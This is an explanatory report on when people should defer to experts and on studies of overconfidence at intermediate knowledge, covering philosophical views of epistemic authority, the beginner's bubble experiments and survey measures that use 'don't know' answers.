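Philosophers also disagree about what people should do with their own opinion after finding an expert. In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that people who realize that an authority believes something should believe it too, and let the authority's belief replace all their own reasons for or against it. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this idea, called *pre-emption*, to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Philosophers who hold the rival view treat the expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh alongside everything else the person knows.

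For numerical estimates, pre-emption means putting a weight of 1 on the advice, which results in the adviser's error variance of 100. The beginner loses little this way, since they could at best reach 94. The intermediate could reach 80 by weighing the two estimates correctly, but in fact weighs them equally and ends up at 125, so pre-emption would be an improvement. Someone whose true typical error is 20 does better to defer completely if they believe their typical error is below about 12, and to weigh the estimates based on that belief if they think it is higher.

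The people whom pre-emption would help most have the least reason to adopt it. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, explains that the argument for pre-emption starts from the viewpoint of a self-reflective person who asks how to form beliefs they would accept on reflection. A partly informed person believes, on reflection, that they are as accurate as the expert, so the argument gives them no reason to defer.

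Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), objects that pre-emption goes especially wrong when a person already agrees with the authority. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a nursing student about 60%, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 93%. If they disagree, the chance that the doctor is right is 86%. Pre-emption would leave the student 90% sure in both cases, which ignores the evidence from the student's own diagnosis. The student should accept the doctor's answer either way, so the dispute over pre-emption affects only how sure the student should be, and perhaps whether to get another opinion. Overconfidence makes a bigger difference, because a student who believed that they were right 95% of the time would keep their own answer whenever the doctor disagreed.

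Adding one's own reasons to the expert's can also go wrong. If the student learned the diagnosis from the doctor's lectures, their agreement is not independent evidence, and counting it as such would make them too sure. Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

### Experts outside their own field

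A person can be an expert in one subject and know only a little about another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) discusses people who pass judgement in fields where they lack the evidence or skills to do it well. One is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won two Nobel Prizes. He claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold, and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its trials found otherwise.

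According to Ballantyne, experts who realize that another field has relevant evidence or skills they lack have a reason to become less confident, unless they have a good defence. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom work. Outsiders are badly placed to tell whether a field is worthless, and those who say their own evidence settles the question would need to explain why specialists still argue about it.

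Ballantyne cites a long line of research suggesting that skills often fail to carry over to new settings. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, experimenters asked middle-school students how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number. They had applied a method that worked in their other maths problems to one where it made no sense.

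Ballantyne sets ordinary people aside, but much of the argument applies to someone halfway through learning a subject. They lack evidence and skills from the parts they haven't reached, so they too have a reason to be less confident. Their gaps may be harder to notice than Pauling's should have been, because a student with one course in medicine is still inside the field, while a chemist moving into medicine crosses an obvious boundary. Ballantyne notes that people sometimes know enough to feel sure that they aren't trespassing but too little to avoid it.

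Ballantyne's remedy for trespassing is to work with someone from the other field, who can say whether an answer sounds right. People who don't think they are trespassing won't look for this advice. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, but only for people with a refined sense of whom to defer to and how. A half-trained person may have learned some facts and methods without yet acquiring that sense.

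### "Do your own research"

The slogan "do your own research" urges people to investigate a question themselves instead of accepting what experts say. People who follow it are often partly informed. Levy describes online groups opposed to Covid-19 restrictions that held tutorials on analysing infection figures. Levy also cites Dan Kahan's finding that Americans on the political right who play down climate change tend to know more about its mechanisms than people who consider it a serious problem.

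Levy argues that non-experts who want to know the truth should nearly always defer to an expert consensus. Even people training to be experts should wait until they are well on the way before relying on their own research, because early mistakes can become entrenched. Levy thinks this danger applies to everyone who isn't an expert in the narrow field, not just near-beginners. So the advice is the same for someone who knows a little as for someone who knows nothing, and it doesn't depend on a peak in overconfidence.

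Levy still allows two kinds of research. In *shallow research*, people consult reliable sources written for non-experts to learn whom to believe, for instance by reading a historian's popular book about a Holocaust denier. In *exploratory inquiry*, they examine the evidence themselves to understand the accepted view, as pupils do when they test a law of physics in class. Pupils who get the wrong result assume they made a mistake, not that the law is false. Levy thinks non-experts should treat their own findings the same way, although many varied failures to confirm the accepted view may eventually count against it.

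In the formula, this means giving expert opinion a weight close to 1. Levy's argument for this is that relying on one's own judgment is worse than relying on a reliable authority and no better than relying on an unreliable one. This comparison leaves out the option of combining a person's judgment with the authority's. If a person and an adviser are equally unreliable and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates halves the error variance. Levy's advice is therefore strongest where people can't judge how much weight their own view deserves.

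Levy also sees no reason in advance why further research should widen the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. But the mechanisms that might produce a beginner's bubble are reasons to expect the gap to widen, at least early on. In Hong and colleagues' first experiment, five minutes with a sheet of symptoms left students less accurate and slightly more confident. Exploratory inquiry may therefore be riskiest for beginners, who have to keep distrusting their conclusions while becoming surer of them.

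Ballantyne and colleagues think that research goes well when people have suitable skills and enough *scaffolding*, meaning the teaching, tools, feedback and social support that turn beginners into competent researchers. Without these, more research can make things worse. For example, mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Some amateurs have still spent decades working on "solutions" and trying to persuade professionals that the proof is wrong.

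Ballantyne and colleagues recommend *humble inquiry*, in which people ask whether they are competent to answer a question before starting, and then defer, get training or proceed with care. But the intermediate in the example above could ask this sincerely, conclude that their typical error is 10, and carry on alone. Ballantyne and colleagues accept that, besides asking, people must be somewhat attuned to their own competence. Partly informed people therefore need outside checks, such as comparing their past answers with the correct ones.

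Buzzell and Rini (2023), in *Doing your own research and other impossible acts of epistemic superheroism*, say that people normally cope with too much information by relying on others, and that withholding trust and trying to work everything out alone is a kind of "superheroics". Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we respond to people "doing their own research?"* describes how people who set out to trust nobody still have to decide whom to trust, and tend to drift towards other sceptics. Suppose two such people each have a typical error of 20. If their errors were independent, averaging their estimates would cut the error variance from 400 to 200. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging would cut it only to 380. Such people may take plenty of advice and gain very little accuracy from it, so counting how often they ask for advice would miss the problem.

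### The case for using partial knowledge

Partial knowledge still has value. If the intermediate and the expert make independent errors, the best estimate gives a fifth of the weight to the intermediate's judgement and is better than the expert's estimate alone. People are most likely to contribute when they have seen something the expert has not. A patient knows when the pain started, for example, and Levy mentions that Indigenous people may know things about managing land that scientists do not.

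Levy also cites the AIDS activists who learned the language of virology and made research more inclusive of people with the disease. Their case is weaker evidence for relying on a little knowledge, because Levy credits them with "genuine competence" in the science.

Someone can also know little about a subject but enough to answer one question about it. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. If the quick test finds nothing, the mechanic can reasonably stop there without knowing what the longer one would show. An amateur who has learned only the quick test could do the same if they know how reliable it is and when it applies.

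Experts can also be wrong together for bad reasons. Soviet scientific institutions promoted Lysenkoism, a false theory of heredity, with disastrous results for farming. Levy accepts that people who defer will sometimes unknowingly follow a corrupt authority, but doubts that their own research would usually do better. A partly informed person who suspects such a failure has better reason to consult experts in other institutions or countries than to trust their own conclusion.

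Finally, studying in order to work without advice can be worthwhile for people who will face the same kind of question many times. An intermediate who asks the adviser about every bridge, and weighs the answers correctly, is left with an error variance of 80 and pays a price equivalent to 100, a total of 180 per bridge. Suppose that study costing the equivalent of 2,000 would reduce their own typical error from 20 to 10. They could then stop asking, and their total would fall to 100 per bridge, so they would recover the cost of the study after 25 bridges. This works only if study does halve their error, which they can check by comparing their later estimates with the true lengths.

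## Experiments that follow people as they learn

Some experiments test whether confidence grows faster than accuracy by teaching people part of a subject that is new to them and measuring both along the way. Each person is compared with their earlier self, so someone who is always confident doesn't distort the result. But nobody becomes an expert in the time these experiments take. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) distinguishes "rank beginners", who have acquired no knowledge, from "experienced beginners", who have gained some but not much. People with intermediate knowledge in these experiments are experienced beginners, such as someone who has diagnosed twenty imaginary patients or finished one university course.

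### Sixty patients with zombie diseases

In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning had people learn unfamiliar tasks, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Participants saw a patient's symptoms, chose a diagnosis, stated the chance that it was right, and immediately found out whether it was. According to Park, each person did this for 60 patients.

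The symptoms were probabilistic clues. Suppose that 70% of patients with one disease have swollen glands, compared with 30% of patients with another, and that the diseases are equally common. Someone who diagnoses by the glands alone will be right 70% of the time, and can do better only by using other symptoms. Learners therefore have to work out which symptoms matter from cases where even the best rule is sometimes wrong.

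In the newsletter *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, Duke summarizes a magazine article by Sanchez and Dunning. At the start, people's average accuracy was 55% and their average confidence was 50%. After a few more correct diagnoses, they thought they were right 73% of the time but were still right less than 60% of the time, so they had gone from slightly underconfident to overconfident by more than 13 points. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the pattern Sanchez and Dunning describe, in which beginners do not start out overconfident but quickly become so.

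Confidence then leveled off while performance slowly improved, which would have narrowed the gap between them. Confidence later began to rise again.

Accounts of these later stages differ. Sanchez and Dunning call the pause a levelling off, while Park calls it a decrease. According to an essay that Dunning co-wrote, excerpted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say do your own research its not that simple* (2022), people made more mistakes and their confidence settled at a level "more in line with their proficiency". The Association for Psychological Science also describes skill as catching up with confidence. But Park writes that overconfidence, once it appeared, kept growing instead of shrinking towards zero. These accounts may describe different parts of the same curve, since the gap between confidence and skill can narrow during a pause and widen afterwards, and the essay leaves out the renewed rise.

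That rise matters for the claim that overconfidence is greatest at intermediate knowledge. The experiments are good evidence that overconfidence increases early on, because people who had seen a few patients were more overconfident than they had been at the start. They are weak evidence that it later decreases, because if Park is right, people were at least as overconfident at the end of the task as in the middle. Someone who has seen 60 patients is still a beginner, so overconfidence might disappear after 600 or 6,000, but nobody in these experiments saw that many.

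The curve is also an average over many people. Suppose that around the twentieth patient, half the learners meet an exception to their rule and lose 10 points of confidence, while the other half gain 10 points. The average stays flat even though everyone's confidence has changed. So even if the average rises, levels off and rises again, a typical learner's confidence may not.

### Theories, speed and payment

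Sanchez and Dunning suggest that people form hasty theories, which later patients contradict. This fits the timing of the surge and the pause in confidence. It fits the renewed rise less well, because better theories would justify more confidence only to the extent that accuracy improved.

Park set out to explain why confidence took nearly the same path in every version of the experiment, however well people did. This result is another difficulty, because if contradicted theories cause the pause, people whose theories failed less often should have paused later or more briefly.

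In a 2020 follow-up, Sanchez and Dunning repeated two of the four versions and timed people's answers. People became faster, and their confidence followed the same path as before. This fits the idea that people mistake ease for skill. But practice both makes people faster and gives them more cases to theorize about, so speed and confidence could rise together without one causing the other. Speed also can't explain the pause unless people stopped getting faster at the same time.

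People may exaggerate their confidence when they have no money at stake, so in one version Sanchez and Dunning paid them for accurate confidence. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists devised to make honest answers the most profitable. In a typical form, a right answer wins £1, and the person names the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of winning. A computer then makes a random offer between £0 and £1. If the offer is above the person's price, they take it, and otherwise they keep their chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a chance worth 60p on average, so they should ask for 60p. If they ask for 73p, they will turn down an offer of 70p for something worth 60p.

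Confidence followed the same path in the paid version, which makes it less likely that people were simply boasting. But with this kind of payment, the penalty for overconfidence is small. In the example, the offer falls between 60p and 73p only 13% of the time, and turning it down then costs 6.5p on average. Being overconfident by 13 points therefore costs less than 1p per patient, which people may not notice or care about.

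### Certainty after a run of right answers

Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018), in *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Park about feedback. They asked people to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "Daxxy" by guessing whether it applied to various objects. Unlike the zombie symptoms, the meaning was a strict logical rule with no exceptions, such as "red and not square". They compared people's learning and certainty with those of an idealized learner that makes the best use of all the evidence.

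People learned much as the ideal learner did, but Martí and colleagues found that how well they had been doing best predicted people's certainty. In an earlier conference paper from the same project, *What Determines Human Certainty?*, which used judgements from 552 people, accuracy on recent guesses best explained certainty. Martí told ZME Science that people could get their first 19 guesses wrong and still feel very confident if they got the last five right.

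Five right answers in a row are weaker evidence than they feel. Suppose that a Daxxy is any red object, but someone thinks it is any object that is red or large. If half of all objects are red and half are large, independently of color, this person will be wrong only about large objects that aren't red, a quarter of the total. They would still get five in a row right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). An ideal learner would remember earlier objects that might rule out the wrong rule.

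This could explain why some people become sure too early, but it doesn't by itself explain the average overconfidence in the beginner's bubble. If everyone's confidence equalled their share of right answers over the last five patients, average confidence would match average recent accuracy. People would be too confident after a lucky run and too doubtful after an unlucky one. Average overconfidence requires good runs to raise confidence more than bad runs lower it. At 60% accuracy, only about 8% of five-patient stretches are entirely correct, so long lucky runs are also too rare to raise the average much.

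In other learning experiments, confidence has tracked accuracy more closely. Žauhar, Bajšanski and Domijan (2016), in *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, taught people to sort simple figures that varied in colour, shape and size, using rules of three levels of complexity. In their first experiment, confidence correlated positively with accuracy, moderately under one rule and more weakly under the other two. In their second, they asked people how close they felt to the solution, and these judgements correlated moderately with accuracy under all three rules.

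Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, had people watch or listen to sequences of two stimuli and estimate how likely each was to follow the other, while those probabilities changed. They also calculated the best possible estimates and how confident an ideal observer would be in them. People's confidence tracked the reliability of their own estimates fairly accurately.

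Learners can have good resolution and still be overconfident throughout, so these results are compatible with a beginner's bubble. But the experiments by Meyniel and colleagues make it hard to argue that people are generally unable to learn from noisy results. Whether a bubble appears may depend on the task, or on whether people are judging a single answer or their grasp of a whole pattern.

### More facts about the same patient

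People can also gain confidence without learning anything general about a subject. In a 1965 study with 32 participants, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked clinicians to diagnose a single patient in several stages, giving them more of the patient's history and test results each time. According to Hong and colleagues, confidence rose substantially from stage to stage while accuracy improved only modestly, so overconfidence grew.

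Oskamp's clinicians learned more about the case at each stage, while their training stayed the same. A person who looks up a sore throat usually learns both about illnesses and about which of their own symptoms matter. Oskamp's result suggests that learning more facts about the case can by itself cause some of the overconfidence.

One possible reason is that new facts often repeat old ones. If a clinician already knows that a patient avoids parties, learning that he also eats lunch alone adds little, but it may feel like a separate confirmation of the diagnosis. If so, overconfidence would grow with the size of the file and have no reason to fall until some fact clearly contradicted the diagnosis. A specialist would then be more overconfident with a thick file than with a thin one, rather than most overconfident at intermediate knowledge.

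The effect is also less certain than its fame suggests. Hong and colleagues revealed symptoms to students in three stages. Among students with no medical information, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 12 to 23 points, but the differences between stages were not statistically significant.

### A video that taught nothing

In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) tested whether confidence can rise when people learn nothing. In two experiments, they asked 780 people to imagine that the pilot of a small commuter plane was incapacitated and that nobody else was left to land it. Some first watched a silent video, 3 minutes and 44 seconds long, that showed pilots from behind, with their hands hidden, as they landed a plane. A retired airline pilot who had trained others called the video "100% useless".

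Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were of landing the plane without dying. In the first experiment, people who had watched the video averaged 38 and the others 29. The video also raised average confidence in landing as well as a pilot, from about 16 to 25. The retired pilot put the true chance of surviving at 10–15%.

In the second, larger experiment, the effect depended on which question came first. When Jordan and colleagues asked about survival first, people's average confidence in surviving was 39 with the video and 29 without. When they first asked people whether they could land as well as a pilot, average confidence in surviving was 30 with the video and 29 without. The researchers suggest that thinking about a real pilot reminded people of the skill involved. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs a further test, but it implies that this kind of confidence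 may drop as soon as people compare themselves with an expert.

It isn't clear why the video raised viewers' confidence. Viewers found it no easier than non-viewers to imagine landing the plane, which counts against a simple explanation based on fluency. However, finding it easy to imagine was more strongly linked to confidence among viewers than among non-viewers. Both groups agreed that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, so viewers hadn't simply decided that the job was easy. Jordan and colleagues speculate that viewers formed mistaken ideas of what the pilots were doing, as learners may do in the beginner's bubble.

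No group watched an unrelated video, so part of the effect might come from watching any video. The study also had no flight simulator to measure anyone's skill, so the only standard of accuracy was one pilot's estimate.

People who hadn't watched the video were already overconfident, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that beginners are cautious. Their average of 29 was about twice the pilot's estimate, although the most common answer in the first experiment was 0. Learners in the zombie experiments, by contrast, began slightly underconfident. One difference is that nobody has seen a zombie disease, while most adults have seen a cockpit in a film, so people who have never flown a plane may not think of themselves as complete beginners.

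### One university course

Atir and colleagues' experiments on introductory courses lasted months rather than minutes, and they led to the idea of a framework that fits too much. The researchers asked students about terms that don't exist, so any claim to know one must be wrong. A bias index, by contrast, can rise simply because people do worse.

*Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), a release from the publisher, INFORMS, describes a study in which students rated their familiarity with real and made-up terms before and after a semester. Those who took introductory finance claimed 56% more knowledge of made-up financial terms at the end than at the start, while students in a class on another topic claimed 8% more. The comparison class matters because students may find terms familiar the second time just from having seen them in the first survey. A similar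 study of a psychology class also found an increase.

The absolute size of a percentage increase depends on the starting point. If students had rated their familiarity with made-up terms at an average of 1 point on some scale, a 56% increase would raise the average to 1.56, which might still mean "I have barely heard of this". Students also claimed more knowledge of real terms, and much of that increase was presumably justified.

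People who choose to study finance might be readier than others to think they know about money. To deal with this problem, Atir and colleagues ran two online experiments in which some people had a short lesson on GPS technology and others had a lesson on something else. Those who had studied GPS were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up GPS terms. Their confidence about real GPS terms that the lesson hadn't covered also matched their actual knowledge less well than the comparison group's did. A single lesson therefore produced some of the effect of a semester of study.

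The psychology students answered the survey again two years later and still claimed to know more made-up terms than they had before the course. If overconfidence normally declines soon after an introductory course, two years should have been long enough for the decline to appear. But some of these students had probably gone on to study more psychology while others had forgotten most of the course, and an average over both groups can't show the effect of continued study.

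Dunning suggests that people with this false sense of mastery may ask for help less often and be slower to accept an expert's view. These studies tested only the false sense of knowledge, by having students rate terms on a list. Someone who wrongly believes they know what a "deferred yield ratio" is might still consult an accountant.

### Financial knowledge from youth to old age

The other two studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* look for the same pattern over a lifetime. Sanchez and Dunning compared people's ratings of their own financial literacy with their actual knowledge at different ages. Self-ratings surged among young adults, levelled off among older people, and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age.

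This resembles the zombie curve, including the renewed rise at the end, but the evidence is weaker. The 25-year-olds and the 75-year-olds were different people, so the comparison doesn't follow anyone as they learn. People who are now 75 started banking under different financial conditions, and they may always have rated themselves differently from today's young adults. Age is also a loose measure of learning, since a 25-year-old accountant knows more about finance than most 60-year-olds.

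We can't subtract a quiz score from a self-rating the way the bias index subtracts accuracy from confidence. Suppose young adults rate themselves 5 out of 7 and answer 50% of the questions correctly, while people in their fifties give themselves the same rating and answer 65% correctly. The older group has better grounds for its rating, but we can't tell whether either group is overconfident, because nobody has said what score a 5 should correspond to. Comparisons like this can show only that self-ratings rise faster than knowledge at some ages and more slowly at others.

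## Surveys that find the peak at intermediate knowledge

A survey can question people at many levels of knowledge at once, whereas a laboratory experiment is too short for anyone to become an expert. The main survey evidence that overconfidence peaks at intermediate knowledge comes from Lackner, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*. They analysed four large surveys spanning 30 years in Europe and the United States, with about 90,000 questionnaires in all according to Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023). People with intermediate scientific knowledge were the most overconfident and had the least positive attitudes towards science.

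### Wrong answers as a sign of overconfidence

The surveys asked factual questions and let people answer "true", "false" or "don't know". Someone who judged their own knowledge perfectly would answer the questions they knew and say "don't know" to the rest, so they would never be wrong. Lackner and colleagues treated a wrong answer as a sign that people thought they knew something they didn't. People don't have to compare themselves with others or say how confident they are, says Cristina Mendonça, one of the lead authors, in *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory that led the study.

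In its simplest form, this is a bias index with two levels of confidence. Suppose someone answers ten of 13 questions, gets seven right and three wrong, and says "don't know" to the other three. If answering counts as full confidence and "don't know" as none, their confidence is 10/13, or 77%, and their accuracy is 7/13, or 54%. The 23-point gap is the share of questions they got wrong. LIP describes the published measure as the ratio of wrong answers to "don't know" answers, which for this person is 3 to 3. The gap and the ratio can change differently as knowledge rises.

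### The Eurobarometer data

An earlier preprint, *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2020), analysed only the European data. It combined 84,469 interviews from 34 countries, collected between 1989 and 2005 in five rounds of the Eurobarometer, a series of opinion polls run for the European Commission.

The 13 knowledge questions covered basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and whether the earliest humans lived at the same time as the dinosaurs. Francisco and colleagues measured knowledge by the share of questions each person got right, so "don't know" counted the same as a wrong answer.

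If people answered only what they knew, then someone with 20% more right answers would say "don't know" to 20% fewer questions. In the data, "don't know" answers fell much faster than that. Francisco and colleagues fitted a curve:

confidence = −knowledge² + 2 × knowledge + 0.1

Taking confidence to be the share of questions that people answered, the curve gives these values:

| Right | Answered | Wrong | "Don't know" | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
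|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 25% | 54% | 29% | 46% | 38% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% | 15% | 70% |
| 65% | 98% | 33% | 2% | 94% |

The gap between confidence and knowledge is widest, at 35 points, among people who get half the questions right. The three numbers in the formula are rounded, and for people who get more than about 68% right, they imply answering more than 100% of the questions, so the formula can't describe the best scorers.

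The last column of the table has no peak. When people at the upper end of this range don't know an answer, they are more likely to answer wrongly than to say they don't know. They make slightly fewer mistakes only because they have fewer questions left to get wrong. Someone who gets 12 of the 13 questions right can make at most one mistake, even if they never say "don't know", so a fall in wrong answers among the best scorers is partly arithmetic. It would be better evidence of good judgement if the best scorers said "don't know" to a larger share of the questions they can't answer. Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who led the study, told Nautilus that people with very high knowledge were more likely than those in the middle to say "don't know".

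Francisco and colleagues found that confidence grew faster than knowledge in each of the 34 countries. The gap was generally largest in richer, better-educated ones, such as Norway, Switzerland and Denmark. This could mean that more schooling makes whole populations more overconfident, or that people in those countries are more willing to guess in an interview.

### How the published study changed

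The published study includes American data, a new survey that the researchers ran themselves, and two direct measures of confidence, none of which were in the preprint. These additions help show that the pattern isn't limited to one set of questions.

The researchers also changed their interpretation. Francisco and colleagues said that their curve confirmed the Dunning–Kruger effect, and wrote in their subtitle that excess confidence "explains" negative attitudes towards science. Lackner and colleagues say that their results differ from current models, and Gonçalves-Sá told Nautilus that they did not see the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the people who know least are the least aware of how little they know. According to LIP, the researchers caution that their study doesn't show causes, that individuals and cultures differed, and that their measure might not work for other subjects or for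 surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily.

Sanchez and Dunning, who named the beginner's bubble, discussed the study in a two-page comment, *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024). They call the measure novel, accept the finding of a peak at intermediate levels, and list "beginner's bubble" among their keywords. The survey finding resembles the results of their experiments, in which confidence rose above accuracy after a few cases. But it isn't clear that the two describe the same thing, because a person who has diagnosed 20 imaginary patients has practised one task for minutes, while a person who knows half of 13 scientific facts may have picked them up over decades.

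### Attitudes towards science

The Eurobarometer also asked whether people agreed with ten statements about science, such as "Science makes our way of life change too fast". The answers were only weakly related to one another, so Francisco and colleagues analysed each statement separately.

They first left out everyone who said "don't know" or "neither agree nor disagree". Among the people who took a side, the most negative were often those who knew least. For example, agreement that it is not important to know about science in daily life fell steadily with knowledge, and the fitted line drops by 57 percentage points between people with no right answers and people with 13. Agreement that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith fell by 42 points, and neither line peaks in the middle.

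The peak appeared when Francisco and colleagues put the neutral answers back, because the people who knew least gave far more of them. Suppose that 100 people from each of three groups consider a negative statement about science:

| Knowledge | No opinion | Agree | Disagree | Agreement among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Intermediate | 10 | 54 | 36 | 60% |
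| High | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

In this invented example, the intermediate group contains the most people with a negative view, but among people who have a view, those with low knowledge are more likely to have a negative one. Someone planning a public information campaign may care most about the number of critics in each group, while someone asking whether a little knowledge turns people against science needs to know why so few people in the low-knowledge group have opinions.

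Francisco and colleagues' mathematical model has the same structure:

negative attitude = confidence × (1 − positive attitude)

In the model, positive attitude rises linearly with knowledge. In the simplest case, where it equals the share of questions a person gets right, the formula gives a negative attitude of 10% for people with no right answers, a maximum of about 44% for those with 39% right, and 34% for those with 65% right. The model produces this peak without needing overconfidence to cause dislike of science. It multiplies a willingness to give opinions, which rises with knowledge, by a dislike of science, which falls with knowledge.

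Other studies suggest that knowledge and attitudes are only loosely related. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* describes a 2008 meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues that found a small positive correlation on average, though it varied in size between studies and was sometimes negative. The University of Bath's *Why do people hold highly variable attitudes towards well-evidenced science?* reports a survey of over 2,000 British adults, which found that people with strongly negative attitudes tended to be overconfident about their understanding.

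### What guessing can produce

People may answer a question without believing they know the answer, because most surveys don't penalize wrong answers and saying "don't know" to a stranger can be embarrassing. The calculation below shows what the results would look like if some people guessed. It was made for this report and does not come from a published criticism.

Four invented people answer 13 true/false questions. When they guess, they are right half the time on average.

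| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, never guesses | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Knows nothing, guesses on 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Knows nothing, guesses on all 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Knows 9, guesses on the other 4 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

The number of wrong answers rises from 0 to 6.5 down the table and then falls to 2. The third person appears to have intermediate knowledge and the greatest overconfidence, but knows exactly as much as the first. Luck would slightly spread out the scores of people who guessed on every question, but about 73% of them would still get between five and eight right. A peak in the middle can therefore appear even if nobody has become overconfident by learning something.

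The third person might not be overconfident at all. If asked how sure they were of each answer, they might say 50% and be right about half the time. Their bias index would then be zero, but they would be as overconfident as possible on Lackner and colleagues' measure.

Blind guessing also makes confidence appear to grow faster than knowledge. People who know nothing get half their guesses right, so the share of questions they answer is twice the share they get right. The preprint's fitted curve starts with about the same slope, because the squared term is tiny for people with few right answers, which leaves the formula close to 2 × knowledge + 0.1. This may be a coincidence, particularly with rounded numbers.

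If every wrong answer were an unlucky guess, people would make about as many lucky guesses, so their true knowledge would be roughly their right answers minus their wrong ones. By that calculation, people who got 50% right and 35% wrong knew only about 15% of the answers.

If people often got more answers wrong than right, that would suggest false beliefs rather than guessing. Someone who guesses blindly will be right about half the time, while someone who firmly believes that antibiotics kill viruses will get that question wrong every time. On the fitted curve, people who answered 25% of the questions correctly answered 29% incorrectly. But grouping people by score puts unlucky guessers into the lower groups, which would also produce some excess of wrong answers. A better test would use one set of questions to sort people by knowledge and another to count their mistakes.

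### Whether the researchers deal with guessing

Francisco and colleagues consider random errors and point out that if wrong answers didn't depend on knowledge or confidence, "don't know" answers would still fall in a straight line as knowledge rose, whereas the data follow a curve. But guessing isn't random in this sense, because people guess only on questions they can't answer and some guess much more than others, so guessing can bend the line.

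They also recognise that the curve could come from a mixture of people who often say "don't know" and people who rarely do. This is one reason they repeated the analysis for each country. But every country probably has both kinds of people, so finding the curve in all 34 doesn't rule out a mixture. Gonçalves-Sá told Nautilus that men are more likely never to say "don't know". Some of them may be sure of every answer, but a man who dislikes admitting ignorance would get the same results as the third person in the table.

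*Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* (McMahon, McClain and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this habit can matter in a different subject. The researchers gave two tests of knowledge about autism to 396 psychologists, speech-language pathologists and audiologists working in American schools. For each person, they divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions answered wrongly, skipped or marked "don't know". They call the result a guessing rate, and it is almost the same quantity that Lackner and colleagues use for overconfidence.

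The guessing rate predicted scores on both tests better than profession, experience or education did. On the harder test, which offered four answers besides "don't know", the average score was 54%. When McMahon and colleagues replaced each "don't know" or skipped question with a random answer, the average rose to 60%. Two people who know equally little about autism can therefore get different scores because one is more willing to guess.

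McMahon and colleagues' results also give some support to the view that wrong answers reflect overconfidence. On the easier test, guessing rates were higher among people who thought they knew more about autism, and on the harder test they were higher among people with more clinical experience of it. Willingness to answer thus seems to reflect both confidence in the subject and a general habit, and a survey that records only the answers can't separate the two.

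In a related debate, political scientists have argued for years about whether "don't know" answers hide partial knowledge, so that cautious people get no credit for hunches that bolder people turn into right answers. Sturgis, Allum and Smith tested this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* and found little partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. Jessee reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015). If the same holds for science, people who say "don't know" are mostly judging themselves correctly, as Lackner and colleagues assume. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, since the person who gave it may have known that they were guessing.

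### Asking people how sure they are

The most direct way to address the guessing problem is to ask people how confident they are. Lackner and colleagues did this as a check, using two measures that don't involve comparison with other people. According to LIP, both confirmed that confidence rises faster than knowledge. (The English press release has "trust", apparently a mistranslation of "confidence".) People who know they are guessing should give low ratings, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But a peak also requires the gap between confidence and knowledge to narrow among people who know more, and LIP mentions these measures only in connection with the rise.

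In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) used a design close to the one McMahon and colleagues recommend, though they were studying another question. In January 2022 they asked 537 British adults to judge 30 statements about viruses, vaccines and probability as true or false, with no "don't know" option. After each answer, people rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident".

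McIntosh and colleagues measured each person's confidence as the midpoint between their average rating for right answers and their average rating for wrong answers, so that people wouldn't appear more confident simply because they got more answers right. This score rose modestly with knowledge, with a correlation of 0.26. The fitted line went from 2.0 for the lowest scorer, who got 28% right, to 2.7 for the highest, who got 97% right. Confidence in wrong answers was low at every level of knowledge. People who knew more were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, while those who knew least were almost equally sure of both.

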